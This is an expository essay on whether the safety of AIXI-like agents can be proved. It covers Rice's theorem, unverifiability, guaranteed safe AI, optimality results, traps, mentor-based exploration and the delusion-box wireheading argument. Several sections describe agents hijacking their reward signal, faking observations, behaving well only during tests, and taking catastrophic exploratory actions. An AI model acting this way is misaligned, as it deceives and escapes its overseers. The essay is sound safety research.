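When the 2012 critic wanted a mathematical proof that AIXI would turn out badly, another commenter reasonably replied that proving AIXI does something we don't want also requires a formal statement of what we want. But proving an agent friendly demands more than proving it unfriendly, because the definition of friendliness must leave out nothing important. One clear violation, such as the death of everyone on Earth, is enough to prove an agent unfriendly.

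Even a clear violation of friendliness is hard to express in AIXI's own terms. In Hutter's theory, an environment is only a rule for producing percepts, with no internal state in which a person could be alive or dead. A theorem about harm would therefore need an addition to the theory, such as a label on certain states of each program or an assumption that all relevant harm shows up in the history.

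Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, collected several dozen attempts to define the problem, from AI "doing the right thing" to strict human control. One of the few formal ones, by the researcher G. Worley, starts from a set of choices $X$, a utility function $U_H$ that scores the choices for humanity, and another, $U_A$, that scores them for the AI. The AI is aligned if, for all $x$ and $y$ in $X$,

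$$U_H(x)\le U_H(y)\quad\text{implies}\quad U_A(x)\le U_A(y).$$

This definition has two unwelcome consequences. An AI that scores every choice the same satisfies it, whatever people want. And where people are indifferent between two choices, the AI must be too, although Worley wanted to let it have its own preferences there. Replacing both "≤" signs with "<" fixes both problems, but we must still assume that $U_H$ exists and that someone can write it down.

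Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulties with that assumption into a normative, an epistemic and a dynamic problem. The normative problem is to decide what the target should be, given that people disagree and that the target could be their instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. The epistemic problem is to find out what people want and what an action will lead to. He imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds. The help looks harmless, but it becomes dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. The dynamic problem is that the target changes, and the AI itself may cause the change.

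The dynamic problem is especially awkward for a powerful reward maximiser. If the specification scores an outcome by how much people approve of it afterwards, the agent can earn a high score by changing either the outcome or what people approve of. If the specification instead freezes human values on a given date, the agent can't gain by manipulating them, but it will also ignore anything people learn later. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and observes that one then has to define a fair process.

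The LessWrong forum post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* breaks "friendly" into separate questions: to what extent an AI has a utility function, how to define humanity's, how closely the two match, and whether the AI's stays the same. Some of these are easy to answer for AIXI because it has an explicit goal and its definition keeps that goal fixed, though a physical machine might not keep its goal fixed. Defining humanity's utility function is as hard for AIXI as for anything else.

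Researchers therefore often try to prove something weaker than friendliness. They may try to show that an agent avoids a specific harm, such as letting a reactor's temperature pass a certain limit. This requires defining only the limit, but the agent could still cause other kinds of harm, even to keep the reactor cool. They may also compare the agent with a mentor, a trusted person who can choose actions in its place, and try to show that the agent almost never does anything the mentor would not do. This doesn't require a definition of harm, but the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes, such as spilling chemicals once a year.

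Yudkowsky also suggested a more manageable goal, which is to prove that an AI will always *try* to be Friendly provided that the transistors in its chip work as they should. Such a theorem concerns how the AI searches for actions, so it doesn't require proving what happens in the world afterwards. AIXI already satisfies a theorem of this form, because it always tries to maximise expected reward. The difficulty is replacing reward with something better.

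### How much a proof can add to confidence

András Kornai, in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, applied the acceptable risk levels of ordinary safety engineering to a machine that might endanger everyone, and concluded that only mathematical proof could achieve them. He expected people to need automated theorem provers just to check such a proof. But *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, who feared that someone would show a design to be safe and that the proof, or its formal definition of "safety", would later turn out to be wrong, as often happens in cryptography.

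Simple arithmetic shows how Dai's point limits Kornai's. Suppose a theorem puts the risk of catastrophe below one in a million under certain assumptions, and we are 99% sure that the assumptions hold. Then we can conclude only that the overall risk is below about 1%. Improving the theorem's bound to one in a billion would barely change this figure. The remaining risk comes from possible errors in the definition of harm and the description of the world, which a proof checker can't test against reality.

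A proof that depends on assumptions is still worth having, because it rules out some errors completely and lists the assumptions so that other people can challenge them one at a time. Without a proof, a commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) wrote, a single overflow error could raise the value an AI assigns to cheesecake from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{50}$.

### Legg's sketch and Legg's theorem

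Some people have argued that the search for such theorems is hopeless from the start. Around 2006 Shane Legg thought he had a sketch of a proof that nobody could prove an AI friendly. According to an essay on the blog Nintil, the sketch did not hold up. A commenter there understood the argument as follows. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules that out. (Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.)

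The same commenter gave the good reply that one can assume the machine is powerful and prove only that it is safe. A theorem of the form "if this machine is powerful, then it is safe" doesn't have to establish how capable the machine is. Gödel's theorem also leaves open which statements are unprovable, so showing that a given safety claim is among them takes a separate argument.

By 2008 Legg seems to have been making a more practical objection. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, someone who appears to be Legg predicts that solving friendliness will take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that people who work on friendliness without a concrete design will probably miss important things. If that is right, a proof might be possible but come only after the first powerful AI is built.

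In his doctoral thesis, Legg also proved a theorem about prediction that people sometimes confuse with the sketch. A predictor reads a sequence of bits and guesses each next bit, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making errors. Legg asked whether a simple program could learn every computable sequence up to some level of complexity.

For any computable predictor $p$, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of $p$'s guess. A program can generate this sequence by running $p$ and flipping its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than $p$, yet $p$ gets every bit wrong. A computable predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of roughly $n$ or more.

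The second half of the result is that a reliable formal system can't prove any particular predictor to be powerful beyond a certain level, which depends on the system's axioms, even though such predictors exist. Suppose the system could prove, for arbitrarily large $n$, that some particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. With $n$ set to a billion, a program could search all possible proofs until it found one for this $n$, then print the predictor named in the proof. Specifying that program takes a description of the formal system plus about 30 bits for the number. But the predictor must have a complexity of about a billion bits, so a far shorter program can't print it.

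Nintil's author inferred that the first superintelligence would probably arise by accident, and that perhaps someone could prove an analogous result about friendliness. (He later wrote that he had become more optimistic about Friendly AI.) Neither conclusion follows from the theorem. It concerns predictors that must handle *every* sequence up to a given complexity, and a machine could be extremely useful without that ability. It covers only computable predictors, whereas Solomonoff's incomputable one has a short definition and a proven bound on its errors. It is also about capability, so it doesn't apply to a proof that assumes capability.

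### Rice's theorem and the containment argument

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result about any property that some programs have and others don't, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. If "safe" is such a property, there can be no universal safety checker.

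Rice's theorem follows from Turing's result on the halting problem. Suppose that a program which does nothing counts as safe, and let $g$ be some unsafe program. Given any program $T$, write a new program that first runs $T$ and then, if $T$ ever finishes, behaves like $g$. The new program is unsafe exactly when $T$ halts. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. (If doing nothing counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of $g$.)

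Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to superintelligence in 2021, and Haider explains their proof in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. The AI is a program $R$ that receives a description $D$ of the state of the world. They assume that $R$ can carry out any computation and can run a routine called HarmHumans. Deciding whether $R$ will ever run that routine would require deciding whether an arbitrary computation that $R$ runs first will finish. Haider concludes that complete control of a superintelligent AI is impossible and that people should manage the risk instead.

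*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, the lack of a procedure that checks all programs doesn't prevent a proof that one particular program is safe. Engineers have produced such proofs for demanding software, including an operating system.

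Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this and added the assumption that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answers that engineers could build the AI not to do so, and that a machine that did would not obviously be intelligent, since the problems we care about are not arbitrary. CSER concedes that a system can be predictable in principle but far too complicated to predict in practice.

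### The 2026 unverifiability paper

The term "unverifiability" comes from Yampolskiy (2016), who wanted mathematicians to study proof checkers, whether people, programs or superintelligences, as mathematical objects. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) is the most ambitious recent attempt to turn the idea into theorems. It defines an alignment property as a set containing some but not all computable functions, so Rice's theorem applies directly.

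Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita attributes to Melo and colleagues (2025) the idea that checking a finite machine exhaustively might avoid the problem. He agrees that an algorithm can check any single finite system, but argues that no algorithm can check all possible finite systems at once. He bases this on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. Even a single finite system may be too large to check in practice. His example is chess, which has roughly $10^{44}$ positions.

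He derives a trilemma from these results: no verifier can be sound (it never passes an unsafe system), complete (it passes every safe one) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time) all at once. The derivation relies on the standard belief that some problems solvable with modest memory still take too long to solve. Großmann observes that hardness results of this kind describe the worst case and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

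The paper also considers systems that rewrite themselves, using a rule that turns each program into its successor. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets a few technical conditions, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. He concludes that even when we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. He also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

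Neither conclusion follows. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ deletes the answer for every input except zero. The successor of a safe program is then always unsafe, so an algorithm that simply answers "no" is always right. As for the second conclusion, imagine a system whose version number $n$ returns $2(w+n)$ for input $w$. Its behaviour changes with every version, and yet one line of algebra proves that all its outputs will be even for ever. (The rule that produces the versions can even ruin some other programs, as the theorem requires, provided it leaves this series alone.)

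His result about testing is more useful. Suppose a verifier checks a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage and passes the system if all the answers are right. Then some system behaves perfectly on exactly those inputs and misbehaves on all the others, so it passes every test but is never safe. This is a simple mathematical version of Yudkowsky's complaint that a system trained by reward can behave well during the tests and disastrously afterwards. The result applies to a verifier that only watches what the system does, and one that can read the program and follow a proof about it may be able to tell such a system from a safe one.

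Haider makes a related argument about self-improvement using Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness. Haider imagines an AI that acts only when it can prove the consequences are good, and that has to design a more powerful successor. This AI can't establish that everything its successor proves will be true. That is an obstacle to one way of building self-improving machines, but it doesn't prevent the first AI from proving particular facts about the second, such as that it never uses a certain motor.

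### Constructing an agent together with its proof

Yudkowsky objected early on to people who declared Friendly AI impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that such a declaration is a claim about every possible mind design, and that "it only takes a single counterexample" to refute it. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled either, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in it. He accepts that a program that plays tic-tac-toe can be completely verified, so the disagreement is about how much more complex a program can be and still be verified.

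A designer can choose a program for which a proof is easy, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a friendliness theorem is possible. For example, let an agent have two parts. The inner part can be any program, however clever or hard to understand, and it proposes an action. The outer part is a short program that runs the inner part for at most a million steps and checks the proposal against a list of permitted actions. If the proposal is on the list, the agent carries it out. If it isn't, or if time runs out, the agent waits, which is always permitted. A proof that this agent never takes a forbidden action needs only a few lines and no knowledge of the inner part.

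A verifier that passes only agents built in this way is sound and fast, but it is incomplete, since it rejects many agents that would have behaved well. That is usually acceptable because a designer needs only one safe agent.

However, the proof covers only which actions the agent takes. A permitted message may be harmless in one environment and start a riot in another. A proof about consequences also needs a description of the world. "Guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that David Dalrymple and others set out in 2024, is based on this idea. It requires a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within the model. The verifier only has to handle one AI and one model, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out, although the proof may be very hard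 to find.

AIXI is likewise a single mathematical object once its universal machine and discounting are fixed. It isn't computable, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly, and there are theorems about it, such as one showing that its predictions converge. But its world model contains every computable environment, including both of the environments with a deadly button, and no guarantee about the consequences of an agent's actions can hold in all of them. A narrower class of environments may allow such a guarantee, but then someone has to argue from evidence that the real world belongs to that class.

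## Do the proofs that AIXI is optimal show that it is safe?

Hutter and others proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, all of which concern reward. The proofs are therefore relevant to safety only to the extent that treating people well earns reward. Some of the results also turned out to be much weaker than they first seemed.

### What Hutter proved

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI maximises its value in the mixture ξ, and a policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. A policy that was never worse than AIXI and somewhere better would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because AIXI's is already the maximum.

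He also proved that if another policy beats AIXI in some environments, it loses at least as much weighted value in others. This is a weak restriction because an environment's weight halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. A policy that loses 0.001 of value in one environment can gain up to 1,024 times as much, or 1.024, in an environment that takes ten more bits to describe. Values never exceed 1, so the result doesn't limit the gain in the second environment. The real world presumably takes far more bits to describe than a toy environment, so a policy could do much better than AIXI in our world while losing only a little value elsewhere.

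In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned the same weighted average into a definition of intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where each value is the policy's value at the start of its life. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises exactly this sum.

A third result concerns "self-optimising" policies, whose average reward per step approaches the best achievable average in every environment of a given class. Hutter proved that if any policy is self-optimising for a class, then the Bayesian agent built for that class is too. The theorem covers, for example, slot machines with unknown odds and ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the process is ergodic if the agent can always get from any state to any other. No policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable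 environments, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that class.

Suppose that in one of these well-behaved environments, cheating a customer earns the agent a reward of 1 and dealing honestly earns it 0.6. Hutter's theorem then guarantees that the agent will eventually cheat almost every time.

Hutter was not satisfied with the results either, and wrote in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that a convincing notion of optimality was still lacking. He thought proving optimality was less of a problem than finding a notion strong enough to matter that some agent could still satisfy.

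### Every policy is Pareto optimal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This includes unsafe policies, so a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal does not show that it is safe.

A policy that never does anything is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. If another policy does better in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A second environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at the next step, or 0 forever if it does anything else. A program can compute this environment because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. The idle policy does better there, so the other policy doesn't do at least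 as well in every environment. The same argument shows that a policy that does as much damage as it can is also Pareto optimal.

### A prior that stops AIXI from exploring

Leike and Hutter also showed how much AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior. Under their "dogmatic prior", AIXI follows a fixed policy π because it expects any departure from π to lead to zero reward forever.

They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent takes any other action. The new prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and ε/2 to ξ, and it is still universal.

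Suppose π is "always press the left button", ε is 0.1, and the agent expects a value of 0.3 from pressing left forever. The weights are 0.5 and 0.05, which become 0.909 and 0.091 when scaled to sum to 1.

| | Scaled weight | Value of always pressing left | Value of pressing right now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ν (punishes departures) | 0.909 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ξ (ordinary mixture) | 0.091 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
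| Weighted average | | 0.3 | at most 0.091 |

The agent presses left. Suppose the right button would give a reward of 1 at every step. The agent never finds this out, because ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as it presses left. After a million steps the weights are still 0.909 and 0.091, even though the agent by then predicts the results of pressing left very well. It will press right only if the reward it expects from pressing left becomes very low.

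Under the theorem, which holds for any computable policy π and any ε above zero, AIXI keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike extended the proof to lists of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, so the result does not depend on the mixture being in the list.

The dogmatic prior is hard to dismiss as too strange for anyone to choose, because it is difficult to say what makes a universal machine natural. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind this prior is unnatural, but with ε = 0.1, any program for the original machine runs on it with just four extra bits. One could require short translations in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but then someone has to choose the reference machine.

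"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also proves the stronger result that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is the only optimal behaviour for AIXI under some universal prior. Under one prior, AIXI therefore spends its whole life doing nothing, and under another it spends its life doing all the harm it can. Yudkowsky had wanted to use AIXI as an acid test because it was completely specified, but a theorem that AIXI is safe or dangerous has to include an assumption about the prior.

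The intelligence measure has the same weakness. An AIXI built on one universal machine can score almost the minimum on a measure built on another, and an agent that does nothing can score almost the maximum if the measure is built on a suitable machine.

A designer could use a dogmatic prior to keep AIXI following a harmless policy, but only while that policy's expected reward stayed high enough. The designer would also need to have a harmless policy already, and AIXI would add nothing to that policy while following it.

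### Why AIXI can stop exploring under an ordinary prior

AIXI can also stop exploring without a dogmatic prior. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Orseau proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal and extended the result to every fixed prior. His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example of a Bayesian agent with two actions, pictured here as levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B either gives 0 forever or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to lever B never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, with the remaining 1/4 spread over later starting steps. Its discount factor is 0.9.

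Trying B once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore early. But suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that B will ever give reward is now 1/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent goes back to A, learns nothing more about B, and so never has a reason to try it again. If B starts giving reward at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

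Meulemans and colleagues note that adding a good exploration method to AIXI lessens the problem. But in a world with traps, more exploration can be fatal.

### Why traps rule out regret bounds

Researchers usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected from the start minus the reward the agent collected. A useful guarantee ensures that regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

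Hutter had already described a pair of environments in which this is impossible. The first action decides whether every later reward is 1 ("heaven") or 0 ("hell"). In one environment going left leads to heaven, and in the other going right does. As with the two deadly buttons, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in must do badly in one of them. Over $m$ steps it loses at least about $m/2$ on average in that environment, so the average loss per step never shrinks.

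Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that assuming the environment is ergodic, a common way to avoid the problem, is an unusually dangerous simplification. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise will often do only slightly worse with another kind, but an algorithm designed for a world where it can recover from everything may fail catastrophically in a world where it can't.

Hutter suggested counting the wrong first move as a single mistake and then judging the agent against what is still possible. He thought this was fairer to an agent that couldn't have known better, but it is less useful to the people affected, because the mistake counts only once even if its effects are permanent.

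### Optimal from inside the trap

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, turned this idea into two definitions. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment ν of the class,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history the agent has actually produced, and $V^*$ is the best value any policy could achieve from that point on. If the environment or policy involves chance, the convergence must have probability 1. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between $V^*$ and the policy's own value goes to zero on average over time. Such a policy may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

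Under both definitions, an agent that enters hell on its first day counts as optimal from the second day on, because every policy does equally badly there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and thought it was probably unavoidable in environments with traps.

"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" proves that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, for any computable way of discounting. For example, suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, but a long enough run of "down" might lead to a reward of 1 forever. To rule this out, the agent has to keep making long runs of "down", and each run brings its value well below the optimum.

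This result need not hold for a policy that uses chance. If the agent explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, for instance, it explores less and less often but never stops. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed such an agent, called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided that it does not become more and more far-sighted over time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) analyses a newer universal agent, AIQI, using the same gap between the agent's value and the best value from its current position. These theorems, too, are about reward, and they compare the agent only with the best it could do from where it is now, whatever mistakes it has already made.

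### Why an agent that tries everything comes to grief

A year after introducing Inq, Cohen and colleagues proved that this kind of optimality is dangerous. They assume "No Heaven", which means that in the true environment no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event becomes inaccessible. The theorem is that if No Heaven holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

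Either the agent gets destroyed, or it ends up unable to destroy itself even if it tries. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent with normal abilities in the real world can nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

They did not need to define destruction. They suggest that one could choose a particular person and treat the agent as destroyed in every history for which this person, if asked at a computer terminal whether the agent seems destroyed, would answer "yes" with more than 90% probability. The theorem holds for whichever histories this test picks out.

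It also holds for events that harm people. If the agent keeps getting chances to cause a fatal explosion, it will eventually cause one.

The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent has mixed two chemicals exactly seven times and never does so again, though it keeps getting the chance. Another environment behaves exactly like the real one until the agent mixes them an eighth time, and gives a reward of 1 at every step after that. A program can compute this environment by running the real one and counting how often the agent mixes the chemicals, so the environment belongs to the class. The agent never mixes them an eighth time, so it has the same experiences in both environments.

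In the alternative environment, the best achievable value is 1 whenever the agent has the chemicals in front of it. The agent's value stays below 1 by some margin, because the real environment contains no heaven. The gap never closes, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent must mix the chemicals infinitely often. By the same argument, it must try every computable procedure, of any fixed length, infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

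The theorem follows because an agent that never stops trying will cause an explosion with probability 1 if each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing one. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents in situations that take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to find out.

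The theorem does not establish when the disaster would happen, and it might be very far off. The theorem also assumes that the agent must succeed in *every* computable environment, including ones that imitate our world for a century and then reward something absurd. A designer who could safely rule out such environments might build an agent that learns well without trying everything, but the designer would have to supply the knowledge of what to rule out.

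The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues think AIXI may be behaving reasonably when it decides that further exploration is not worth the risk. But whether it decides this before or after a fatal experiment depends on its prior, so this doesn't guarantee safety either.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent that can't safely learn what is dangerous by itself needs help from someone who already knows. People can make its surroundings safer, as parents do when they make sure a child may break an arm but not its neck. They can also let the agent hand over decisions to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert at earning reward, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the disaster they fear.

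Mentee starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over possible mentor policies. At each step it defers to the mentor with probability β, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value, as AIXI would. The probability of deferring is

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,G_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

$G_{m,k}$ is how much Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to learn from $m$ steps of mentoring, measured by how much its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would change. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The sum over $m$ covers periods of mentoring of every length, and the sum over $k$ gives Mentee some chance of completing a period it has already begun.

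Cohen and colleagues proved two theorems about what happens in the long run, both with probability 1:

- The probability of deferring goes to zero.
- Mentee's value becomes at least as high as the mentor's, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero.

Both results require Mentee's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's real policy. They also require a horizon that does not keep growing. The first result holds because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If β exceeded some fixed level infinitely often, Mentee would learn an infinite amount. As Mentee has less left to learn, its predictions of what the mentor's policy and its own would achieve become accurate. If the mentor's policy were still better by a fixed margin, Mentee would detect this and change what it does.

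These theorems do not make Mentee safe overall, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because only its exploration is as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts on its own judgement, it may generalise badly and destroy something. The second theorem would still hold, because it compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position, even if that position is inside a trap.

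This can happen on the first step, when the formula for β allows only $k=0$ and its terms add up to at most 0.645. Mentee therefore has at least a 35% chance of choosing its first action itself, before it has learned anything. In one of Hutter's two heaven-and-hell environments, that choice sends it straight to hell, however good the mentor is.

### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a simulated 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and entering one gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

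They compared Mentee with its mentor and with three asymptotically optimal agents: Inq, BayesExp (which explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough) and a Thompson sampling agent (which repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were real). The agents planned approximately, looking six steps ahead, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

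Mentee earned more than all four. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of its steps, but it did better than the mentor because it could return to dispensers that the mentor found only by chance.

The experiment is a fair illustration of the theory, but it tested an easy case. The mentor knew where every trap was and never made a mistake. The agents also had a simple model of what each cell might contain, whereas a universal agent would have to consider every computable world.

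A mentor makes even a regret bound possible in some environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Vanessa Kosoy for worlds with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. Her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there before. If the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action, the agent's total regret is finite. In a general environment the same state may never come up twice, so this rule would leave the agent with no permitted actions. Later designs instead make the agent pessimistic about its plans, so that it hands over to the mentor when it can't rule out a bad result.

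## Can it be proved that AIXI would take control of its own reward?

The proof is simple for AIμ, the agent that already knows the true environment, if tampering with its reward signal would give it a higher value than any policy that leaves the signal alone. AIμ always follows a policy with the highest value, so it tampers. The outcome is less certain for AIXI because it has to learn about its environment. It may never discover that tampering is possible, or it may expect tampering to end badly.

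### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the charge precise by adding one device to the theory. They split the agent's world into an inner environment, which contains the intended task, and a "delusion box" that sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program $d_t$ for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the inner environment produces, $o^e_t$, and the agent receives the result:

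$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

Initially, the program passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau treat the reward as part of the observation, so the agent can switch to a program that replaces every reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. They also assume that the inner environment can't read the program, so people in that environment could notice that the agent had stopped working but couldn't see why.

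The box stands for any way a machine might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent is likely to find such a shortcut, because it will have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings. Even simple robots find shortcuts of a kind. A robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns to drive in circles.

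Ring and Orseau compared four universal agents that differ only in what they maximise and how they weight the future. AIXI is a special case of one of them, the reward-seeking agent.

| Agent | What it maximises | Conclusion | Support for the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Sets its reward to 1 | Calculation that assumes a strong enough belief in the box |
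| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged by its observations, as early as possible | Fakes the observations | Calculation that assumes a strong enough belief in the box |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Makes its inputs predictable | Informal argument |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out, by weight | Does not use the box consistently | Informal argument about an agent that knows its world |

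For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, since the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if every world without a box pays the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

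$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists, and if it yields 0.9, about 91% sure. These thresholds are cautious. If the agent loses no reward by sending a program to a nonexistent box, and honest work yields less than 1, any probability above zero that the box exists is enough.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence in the box before using it. It halves the value of a success for each step of delay. Suppose the real goal takes 20 steps and the agent can fake the necessary observations in 5. Then it uses the box if it assigns the box a probability above $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003.

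A prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns how its world works, and it makes more of them the more complex that world is. It makes fewer mistakes learning that the delusion box exists than learning everything about the world behind it. Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent believes the box exists, it will use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence and never observe the world again.

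The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a sequence it wrote itself, because that sequence doesn't help it distinguish the worlds that contain a box. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will not keep using the box if it already knows its world, and they expect the same of one that still has to learn about its world. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. But their argument shows only that the agent would do what its designers specified. It would be interested in every part of its environment, including the people, and nothing in its goal rules out harmful experiments. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, later work found that this kind of agent gets distracted by random noise.

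### Why the argument doesn't cover every version of AIXI

Ring and Orseau presented "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems, and gave proofs where they could. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) says that their arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs, and that they are not specific to AIXI.

The calculation for the reward-seeking agent is correct, but it doesn't explain why the agent would become sure enough that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored until its estimate of $P$ is high enough for the argument to work. This assumption can fail because AIXI sometimes stops exploring too early.

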